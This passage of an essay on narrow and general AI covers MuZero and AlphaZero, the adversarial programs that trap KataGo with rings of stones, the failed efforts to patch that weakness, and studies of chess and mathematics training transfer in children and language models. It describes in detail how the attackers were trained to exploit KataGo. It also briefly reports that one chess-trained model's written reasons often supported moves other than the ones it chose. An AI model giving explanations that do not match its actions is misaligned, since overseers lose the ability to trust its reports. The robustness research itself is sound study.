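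In training, the software takes a position from an earlier game and gives the network only the next five moves that the program actually played. After each one, the network has to predict what happened:

*l* = Σ [ error(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + error(*z*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + error(**π**ₖ, **p**ₖ) ] + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The sum runs from *k* = 0, the starting position, to *k* = 5. The reward *u*ₖ, the result *z*ₖ and the search proportions **π**ₖ come from the recorded game, and *r*ₖ, *v*ₖ and **p**ₖ are the network's predictions of them. The hidden states only have to contain whatever is useful for these predictions. They don't have to look like a board, so MuZero may represent the game in a way no person would recognise.

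MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Across 57 Atari video games, its median score was about twenty times that of human testers on the usual scale. It received the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the future positions it simulated. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that their method does not directly address games such as poker, in which players can't see each other's cards.

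### The method carried over, the player did not

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be "general *and* strong". That is true of the learning method. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The chess network played 44 million games in training, all of them chess.

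It could not have played Go anyway, because of what goes in and what comes out:

| Game | What goes into the network | Moves it can choose between |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 19 × 19 board, 17 layers | 362 |
| Chess | 8 × 8 board, 119 layers | 4,672 |
| Shogi | 9 × 9 board, 362 layers | 11,259 |

Each input layer is a grid of numbers the size of the board. In chess, for example, one layer has a 1 wherever the player has a knight and a 0 everywhere else. Other layers give the preceding positions, whose turn it is and whether castling is still allowed. The output for chess has 73 numbers for each of the 64 squares, one for each way a piece might leave that square. The output for Go has one number for each point where a player can put a stone, and one for passing. So the Go network has no input for a knight and no output for moving one. An engineer could add the missing layers, but their weights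 would be untrained.

Smaller changes would do varying amounts of damage. Chess without castling would probably cause little trouble, since AlphaZero has trained on countless positions in which castling was no longer possible. If bishops could also jump like knights, the engineer would update the simulator and the search would include the new jumps. But the network's evaluations would still reflect the old rule, and might treat a king as safe when a bishop could jump in and attack it. Searching further would correct some of these errors. MuZero would be worse off because its model of what follows from a move is also learned, and it would need many new games to change that model. A 10 × 10 board would not fit the chess network's inputs and outputs.

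A chess player who hears the new rule for bishops can start a game immediately. They will play worse than usual, but they can work out some of the consequences from the rule itself. McCarthy wanted the advice taker to do roughly the same.

Developers can make a game-playing program broader by varying its training. KataGo, a free Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, trained on boards from 7 × 7 to 19 × 19 and under several sets of scoring rules, with the current rules given as input. It can therefore switch between many versions of Go without retraining. This makes it less narrow than AlphaZero's Go player, but only across variations its developer anticipated.

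These programs support Mitchell's point that a large gain in one field can leave other abilities unchanged. The support is limited, because a network that can't take a Go board as input couldn't have shown any transfer to Go. Language models that play chess are a better test, since they can at least accept questions about other subjects.

### A blind spot in KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program that is far better than any human at Go is also reliable at it. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

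The attacking program learned in roughly the same way as AlphaZero, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When searching, it used a version of the formula above for its own turns and used KataGo's network to predict the move on KataGo's turns. The researchers let it query that network on any position, but not see the weights. Because it would have learned little from losing every game, the attacker started against an early, weak version of KataGo. When it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version and then let KataGo search more deeply.

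The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. When the researchers blocked such passes, that attacker lost every game. They then trained a second attacker, which found a more interesting strategy.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it. KataGo's stones then form a ring around the group, and the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could usually still save the ring, for instance by capturing some of the stones around it, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99%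 for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only gradually. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% at ten million, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

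The attacker is not a good Go player and loses to human amateurs. Wins at Go can therefore form a cycle, in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, which was based on KataGo. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. The trap also worked by hand against Leela Zero, another leading program, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

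A match in July 2026 gives an idea of how large a nine-stone handicap is. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin received a two-stone handicap. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), this was worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. In the second game Shin settled as much of the board as possible early on and then protected his lead, rather than relying on a trap. The best human therefore seems to need about two stones' help in ordinary play, although an amateur who knew about the rings could give a similar program nine.

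### Attempts to repair it

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix a single known weakness in Go programs, which ought to be easy in a well-defined game.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already tried the most obvious defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions with a ring in them. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but when the researchers trained it further against the improved KataGo, it learned to make a slightly different ring. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, gives its win rate at 65,536 visits as 27%. Wu added positions from these attacks to the training, but another attacker, which made larger, longer rings, won 56% of games against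 the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

One attacker exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason when the rule against repeating an earlier position prevented KataGo from capturing back. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input even marked the moves the rule forbade. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

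Tseng and colleagues then spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker to beat the current defender and a defender to beat the current attacker. The final defender could beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender, won 81% at 512 visits. The defence had some effect, since this attacker's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, according to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*.

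The remaining idea was that the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on the transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This made self-play the more likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never build such a ring, or never punish one, and so get no practice in judging them.

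None of these results rules out a better defence. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little computing, and thought that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence. They also suggested training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack.

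### A missing concept, or a gap like anyone's?

Tseng and colleagues conclude, with good reason, that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs easily learn, the ring. The rings that defeated each new defence differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but these differences hardly matter to a human who understands why one ring is in danger. KataGo practised on many examples and mostly learned to handle those.

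Strong programs have missed other things that beginners know. In a "ladder", one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and beginners learn to check whether another stone lies in its path. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program of the AlphaZero type, often mishandled ladders. KataGo's developer addressed the problem partly by hand, adding an input that marks stones an opponent can capture in a ladder.

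But the word "concept" may be too strong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring or left it open. Activity in part of the network differed considerably between the two positions. So the network does detect something about rings, even though it evaluates their safety incorrectly. Deeper search often rescues KataGo, because it can sometimes find a danger that the network initially misses.

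The alternative is that every player has gaps, and KataGo's became famous because somebody looked for them so thoroughly. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no player can be perfect. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero on two much smaller games, Connect Four and Chomp, a game about taking bites out of a rectangular grid. Researchers can compute the best play exactly in both. AlphaZero became strong at both games but still didn't regularly find the best play. An extra training signal helped considerably, especially in Chomp, so some of these gaps came from the training method and not from the difficulty of the game.

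Human players might do no better than KataGo if they could be attacked in the same way. Nobody can make a copy of Shin Jin-seo that never learns or gets tired, play it millions of times and check what it would do in any position. Anyone who could might well find a silly-looking sequence that beat him every time. The comparison between KataGo and human players is unfair in this respect, and the existence of a winning attack is weak evidence about whether a program understands Go.

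KataGo's failure to adapt after the attack is more informative than the attack itself. A human champion who lost a ring would work out what had gone wrong and watch for rings of every kind from then on. Strong players could also explain the danger to a novice in a few minutes. KataGo's network does not change during a match, so it can lose the same way repeatedly, and even retraining left it open to slightly different rings. A 2023 comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. Either KataGo nearly had the right concepts and more training would fix the few remaining bugs, or it had so many errors that a new attack would always turn up. The experiments up to 2024 seem to fit the second possibility better, at least with the amount of extra training that anyone had tried. They support the view that KataGo lacks a general grasp of when a group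 is safe, though they don't prove that self-play could never produce one.

This failure has little to do with everyday common sense, since saving a ring of stones requires no knowledge of life outside Go. KataGo also stayed within its speciality, unlike Mycin, which arguably left its own with cholera. The board, rules and aim of the game were the same as in training, and only the positions were unusual. Confining a specialised system to its own field therefore does not guarantee that it will face only situations it can handle, especially if someone is looking for ones it can't.

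## Whether learning chess helps with anything else

Researchers can test whether chess training helps children and language models with mathematics, but they can't test this in AlphaZero, which cannot take a mathematics test. Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer in people for over a century, and AI researchers have recently run similar experiments on models.

### What chess players learn

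In experiments published in 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth found that people who practised judging the areas of paper shapes improved much less on shapes of a different size or form. They concluded that a skill carries over only as far as two tasks share elements. If so, how much chess helps with mathematics depends on what chess players learn. Habits such as concentrating and thinking ahead would be useful in many subjects, but knowledge of chess positions would not.

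Experiments that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973 suggest that much of a chess master's skill is knowledge of positions. They showed a chessboard for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, and asked each to set up the pieces from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about 4. The master's advantage nearly vanished when the pieces were placed at random, even though a better general memory would have helped just as much with those positions. Chase and Simon proposed that masters have learned a huge number of familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as a single unit. These groups rarely appear on a random board, and knowing them would not help with an unrelated subject such as algebra.

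Chess players may also pick up useful habits of thought. Good players often do well at school, but this doesn't show that chess helped them, since clever children may be more likely to take it up. To find out, researchers have to teach chess to some children and not to others, and then compare them.

### Chess lessons in schools

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, pooled 24 studies comparing 2,788 young people who learned chess with 2,433 who didn't. The chess groups did better on tests of mathematics, reading and general cognitive ability by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, which would be enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 63% of it. Studies with at least 25 hours of chess had a larger average effect (0.43) than shorter ones (0.30).

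Most of the control groups had carried on as usual, so the apparent benefits may not have come from chess itself. Children who get a new activity and an enthusiastic instructor may try harder for a while, and their teachers may expect more of them, whatever the activity is. To separate the effect of chess from that of novelty, a study needs an active control group, which gets a different new activity. Only one of the 24 studies had anything like this, and its chess group did no better. None combined tests before and after, fully random allocation, an active control group and a group that did nothing new. In later meta-analyses of chess, music and memory training, Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller effects. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports two experiments they ran, in which some children learned chess, others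 learned draughts or Go, and others learned no game. Chess had no significant advantage in either experiment.

The largest test took place in England in the school year 2013/14. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools* reports that it involved 100 schools and 4,009 pupils aged nine and ten, and that the lessons generally replaced subjects such as music or PE. According to the ISRCTN trial registry, the researchers randomised whole schools, which keeps chess pupils from teaching the game to the control group at playtime. The children took their national tests in June 2015, a year after the lessons ended. The researchers found no evidence of any effect on mathematics, reading or science, even though the control schools had no substitute activity and a lasting boost from novelty would therefore have favoured chess.

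*School Chess Fails PR Test*, an article on Chess.com, objects that 30 hours of lessons is very little for changing exam results a year later, and that the quality of the teaching may have varied. Earlier studies weaken the objection about hours, since 25 hours had seemed to be plenty in them. The delay is a better point, because a short-lived benefit could have faded before the tests. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a lasting benefit from as much chess as a school is likely to teach, but it doesn't show what ten years of serious play would do.

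### A language model that learned chess

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on chess and compared its scores in other subjects before and after. The model is open and fairly small, with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on conversations about chess, then on reasoning that language models had written during games, keeping examples that ended in a good move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with the chess program Stockfish scoring the model's moves.

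They then gave the model tests unrelated to chess. AIME 2025 has 30 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. ZebraLogic contains puzzles about who lives in which house. In one, four people live in a row of houses, and the clues establish that the engineer lives in house 1 and the fantasy reader in house 2. Eric is a teacher who reads science fiction, so he lives in neither. He also lives somewhere to the left of Arnold, which rules out house 4, so Eric lives in house 3 and Arnold in house 4.

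| Training | AIME 2025 (%) | ZebraLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 18.6 | 25.9 |
| Chess fine-tuning | 15.4 | 30.4 |
| Chess fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on chess | 19.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics | 19.7 | 42.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 21.3 | 28.0 |

Liu and colleagues count the chess-trained model's gains on AIME and logic puzzles as positive transfer, but the two gains differ greatly in size. The AIME gain was about a fifth of one problem, which could easily be chance, and training on mathematics without chess did better. Success on medium-sized logic puzzles rose from 12.1% to 55.4%, and on large ones from 0% to 14.5%. Scores on some other tests, including reading comprehension and one programming test, fell by a point or two.

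Most of that gain came during reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning alone added only 4.5 of the 22.1 points. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also helped, adding 12 points after the same chess fine-tuning, compared with 17.6 for practice on chess. Without the chess fine-tuning, practice on mathematics added only about 2. The fine-tuning seems to have given the model something that later practice of either kind could build on.

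Chess training probably gave the model a way of working through problems more than knowledge of chess. In the puzzle about Eric, the original model went through the clues and then gave an answer that broke two of them. The chess-trained model tried Eric in different houses, reached an apparent contradiction, went back, and checked its finished answer against all ten clues. One of its steps was invalid, but the answer was right. Its chess remained poor. With a list of legal moves to choose from, it solved 10.5% of chess puzzles, up from 1.4%, and without the list it solved only 3.4%. Such limited chess ability is unlikely to explain why its logic score nearly doubled.

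The model may even have been able to work this way already. Qwen3-8B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and Liu and colleagues ran their tests with that mode off. Chess training may have led the model to reason that way even with the mode off. To find out whether chess mattered, they would need the equivalent of an active control group, a copy of the model fine-tuned on equally careful reasoning about another subject. None of their comparisons included one.

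The results fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory quite well. Solving a logic puzzle and choosing a chess move both involve trying a possibility, seeing where it leads, and dropping it if it fails. The model hardly improved at competition mathematics, which often requires facts and techniques that chess never uses.

### Good at puzzles and nothing else

A high score on chess puzzles is poor evidence that a model has learned something it could use elsewhere. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) describes KinGPT, a tiny language model with 25 million parameters, trained only on chess positions paired with the best move. It can continue a position with a move but cannot do anything else, such as explain the move or answer a question.

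Tang compared KinGPT with ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on games, puzzles, commentary and chess websites. The test used 300 checkmate puzzles, which required a correct move in 600 positions. The best version of KinGPT got 84.6% of the positions right, while the better version of ChessGPT, which is 120 times as large, got 27.9%. KinGPT had not trained on any of the test positions, so it can't have memorized the answers. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the impressive puzzle scores of chess-trained language models.

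The result shows that a model can do well on these puzzles without any broader understanding, but it leaves open how ChessGPT solves the ones it gets right, since two systems can reach the same answer in different ways. Still, a model's puzzle score is not enough evidence that it reasons strategically.

Tang also trained separate versions on different kinds of position. A version trained on puzzles got 81.7% of the test positions right, while one trained on positions from Stockfish's games against weaker copies of itself got only 2.2%. We can't tell from this result whether learning to play games helps with puzzles, which also require finding the best move, because the versions differed in the amount of data as well as the kind. The puzzle version had 13,341,057 distinct positions and the game version had 54,681, about 1/240 as many. The game version had a twentieth of the total training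 but still went over each of its positions about twelve times as often. Only 28.3% of its answers were legal moves, so it had not even learned how the pieces move. With so little variety in its training, it might have failed on any test. A fair comparison would give both versions the same number of positions.

### Chess on strange boards

Transfer within chess is easier to study, because researchers can change the board a little at a time. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish's choice of move in more than 500 million positions. The model chooses a move from the current position without searching ahead. Before training, they removed every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops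 of one side on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, so they provide a natural test of how the model handles unfamiliar material.

They also tested starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and artificial boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks.

| Type of position | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
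|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one kind than usual | 97% | 30% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90% | 2% |

The model nearly always made legal moves, even in positions with 15 knights, which suggests it had not only memorised whole positions. On 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves. All four involved a pinned piece, one that can't move because it is shielding its own king from attack. But 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece, so the model usually handled those correctly too.

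Good play carried over less well. The figure for Chess960 is partly misleading, because a starting position offers several reasonable moves and the model may have chosen a different one from Stockfish. Whole games are a better guide. In a tournament against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. On the website Lichess, where most of its opponents were not Stockfish, its ratings for the two games were nearly the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also do worse when the starting position is shuffled, because they rely on memorised openings.

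The hardest variant was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. The model came last, with a Lichess rating higher than only 8.4% of players' (1178). It still made legal moves about 96% of the time, and won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White.

Horde is not quite a fair test of whether the model can adapt. The model's input describes the pieces on the board but has no way to specify a new aim. It was still imitating moves that lead to checkmate, even though its opponent had no king. A person who hadn't been told the rules of Horde would also play badly, though they would probably ask about the missing king.

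### A puzzle that is too easy

A much smaller experiment shows how jagged ability comes about. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He wrote each puzzle as a sentence. The first 16 symbols gave the starting board, each later symbol named the tile to slide into the gap, and a full stop meant the puzzle was solved. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards to produce the training text.

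The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests it made exactly the same moves as the program it had learned from. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the model had trained on only a million. But when Bhatia gave it a board that needed a single move, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its mistakes couldn't be detected from its confidence.

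This is because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would most likely include none. The model had made the final move of a solution a million times during training, but always after a long series of other moves. It had probably never started from a nearly finished board.

People fail on hard boards before they fail on easy ones. Anyone who can restore a thoroughly scrambled board can finish one that needs a single move, because they know what the moves are for. Bhatia's model had learned to continue a certain kind of text, and nothing in its training required it to check whether the tiles were in order before starting. Adding a few thousand easy boards to the training data would probably fix this fault, as adding examples of rings partly did for KataGo. But somebody has to think of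 the gap first, and it is not obvious that a model that solves hard puzzles needs practice on easy ones.

### How well general models play chess

The reverse question is whether a model with broad training can play chess without becoming a specialist. The text that language models learn from contains plenty of chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) notes that an early model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, played surprisingly well just by predicting the next move, with a rating of around 1700, a respectable club level. Some later models that could reason in words did not match it.

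In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues had 13 language models available in 2025 play more than 800 games against one another, against a program that picks legal moves at random, and against Maia-1100, a program that plays roughly like an average human on Lichess. No language model beat Maia-1100. OpenAI's o3 came closest, with a rating of 1948 on ChessArena's own scale, compared with 2220 for Maia-1100 and 1524 for the random player. Several models ranked below the random player, mainly because they forfeited games by answering in the wrong format or making illegal moves.

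On puzzles, o3 also did far better than the other language models. It solved 55.6% of them when it had a list of the legal moves, and none of the others reached 15%. It failed in a more familiar way than Bhatia's model did. Its success rate fell steadily from 97.9% on the easiest puzzles to 1.4% on the hardest, much as a human player's would.

In August 2025 o3 also won a chess exhibition for language models on Kaggle, a platform for AI competitions. In the spring of 2026 Dionisopoulos and colleagues still considered it the best reasoning model at chess, and knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since o3, so these results show what general models could do in 2025, not what they can do in December 2026. They also show that a model could be very good at mathematics and programming and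 still lose to an average amateur at chess.

One possible reason is that these models knew too little about chess to reason about it. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A specialised chess network scored each move, so that a decent second choice still earned some reward. The models stopped improving at 25–30% of puzzles solved, while systems with a rating of 1800 solve 66.5%. Fine-tuning two of the models on a thousand of o3's explanations before the reinforcement learning didn't raise this limit. Hwang and colleagues also gave the original models a position and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. The models never got it right. The answer had to be in a compact notation where a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, but a player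 who can't keep track of five moves will find it hard to plan ahead.

Further training can make a small model much better at chess. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that beat gpt-oss-120b, a far larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess tasks. It was still weak in full games against o3, possibly because its training had concentrated on positions from the middle and end of the game. They also found that the way a model learned chess affected whether its explanations matched its moves. When they first taught a model to name the best move immediately, reinforcement learning led it to choose good moves, but its reasons often supported different ones. When they first taught it to write out the next few moves for both sides, its reasons mostly matched its choices. If a model's written reasoning doesn't influence its choice of move, practice at chess may do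 little to improve its reasoning about other things.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already knows. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this was partly true. They pre-trained models of many sizes on human chess games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. The better a model had learned to predict human moves, the better it usually solved puzzles after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the chance that a model would choose a correct move it already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led models to correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with a language model trained on mathematical text, the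 versions with more pre-training again improved faster.

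## Language models trained on mathematics

Companies that build language models care far more about mathematics than about chess. Answers to mathematics problems are easy to check automatically, and researchers often treat a model's score on them as a measure of its general reasoning ability. If training on mathematics made a model better at everything else, narrow training would be a way to make models versatile.

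### An audit of existing models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that anyone can download. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other subjects that require reasoning, such as programming and science, and four of what they called non-reasoning tasks, such as conversation and following instructions. They compared each model trained to reason against the model it was built from.

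Training method predicted the results better than model size or design. All nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitated worked solutions, got worse on average at the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning got better.

But the two sets of models also had different starting points. All six reinforcement-learning models began as raw pre-trained models, while seven of the nine fine-tuned ones began as finished assistants, whose scores had further to fall. For example, the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.4% on instruction-following and the assistant version scored 80.0%. SimpleRL-7B, trained from the raw version, rose to 48.4%, while S1.1-7B, trained from the assistant version, fell to 40.2%.

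### The same problems, taught in two ways

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, one copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, another copy made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for each right answer.

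| Test | Before (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
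| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised its score on all eight other tests, though by less than a point on instruction-following. Fine-tuning helped with science and planning but made the model worse at programming, healthcare questions and all four non-reasoning tasks. Another copy, fine-tuned on solutions without long deliberation, improved much less at mathematics and also got worse at those four tasks.

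### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise how far the gains spread with a Transferability Index. For each group of tests, they calculate the average relative gain:

gain = average of (new score − old score) / old score

They then compare the gain in another group with the gain in mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100% × (gain in the other group) / (gain in mathematics)

For the reinforcement-learning model, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.76. On the non-reasoning tasks, they are 1.82 for CoQA, 0.09 for MC-TACO, 0.01 for IFEval and 0.14 for HaluEval, which average 0.52. Dividing the second average by the first gives an index of 29.3%. The fine-tuned model's index is −41.2%.

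Most of that 29.3% comes from CoQA. Without it, the average gain on non-reasoning tasks is only 0.08, and the index falls to about 5%. CoQA has such a large effect because its starting score was low, which makes any improvement look large in relative terms. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, 104.5%, comes from a tiny model whose CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3% and whose HaluEval score rose from 1.1% to 2.1%, while its other two scores fell.

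The planning test distorts the index for other reasoning in the same way. Calculated from the scores in the table, the index is about 84% for reinforcement learning and 86% for fine-tuning, although the published figures are 79.6% and 68.6%. Without the planning test, the calculated values drop to about 15% and just below zero. So reinforcement learning does better than fine-tuning, but its gains outside mathematics are much smaller than the headline figures.

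The index also depends on how much mathematics a model learned. The copy that imitated short solutions had a smaller average loss on non-reasoning tasks than the other fine-tuned copy, but its index is far worse, at −250.2% compared with −41.2%. Its gain in mathematics was only 0.18, and dividing the loss by such a small number made the index strongly negative.

### Transfer or better-formatted answers?

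A model that can solve competition mathematics but gets 10% on simple questions about a passage probably understands the passage but answers in the wrong form. The reference answers in CoQA, a test made up of such questions, are very short. A common scoring method measures how closely the words in a model's answer match those in the reference answer, so extra words lower the score. If the reference answer is one word and a model gives it along with eight others, it scores 0.2 out of 1.

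Huan and colleagues' own results support this explanation. They also tested the finished assistant version of Qwen3-14B, which can either deliberate at length before answering or reply directly. It scored 44.1% on CoQA and 70.7% on HaluEval when it replied directly, but 2.6% and 5.5% when it deliberated, even though it had the same knowledge both times. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing at random would score about 50%. Forgetting the facts therefore can't alone explain the fine-tuned model's score of 2.3%.

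In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues published a similar experiment, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, with the same base model and nearly the same problems. Reinforcement learning again raised the CoQA score, from 11.8% to 53.6%, but this time instruction-following fell from 66.2% to 59.6% and HaluEval from 35.8% to 29.1%. On these results, the non-reasoning index would be about 125% with CoQA and about −1% without it. The same untrained model scored 54.3% on the planning test, compared with 10.7% in the earlier study, so much of the earlier gain in planning probably came from how the test was run.

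Some of the changes went beyond format. One HaluEval question asks whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, and the accompanying text dates *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. The model had to judge a proposed answer that *First for Women* came first. It correctly identified this answer as false before training but accepted it afterwards, and both responses were in the required form.

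There is also some evidence of real transfer. Programming scores, which depend on whether the code works, rose in both experiments, from 29.7% to 40.6% and from 29.4% to 35.3%. Scores on MC-TACO, which asks about things like how long everyday events last, also rose in both. Cheng and colleagues scored that test by the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, so the wording of its replies didn't affect the score.

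But when they trained a different model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same mathematics, its programming score barely changed and its MC-TACO score fell from 76.5% to 68.1%. They conclude that success in the training subject "does not reliably predict" results on other tasks. This supports Mitchell's view that progress in one field need not bring general intelligence closer.

Earlier studies also found limited transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics left performance in programming and science roughly unchanged and made the largest models worse at a logic puzzle. Training on chess had helped a smaller model with similar puzzles. Like Huan and colleagues, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning preserves a more balanced set of skills than fine-tuning, but it reports only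 limited gains outside mathematics.

### Why reinforcement learning may do less damage

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning preserves other abilities because it changes the model less. It trains the model on its own solutions, while fine-tuning makes the model imitate somebody else's solutions word by word, including their style.

They first measured changes inside the network. For each layer, they reduced its activity to two numbers and calculated how far the average had moved during training. On mathematics questions, the average shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for fine-tuning on long solutions. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to possible next words, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

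*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) ln [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

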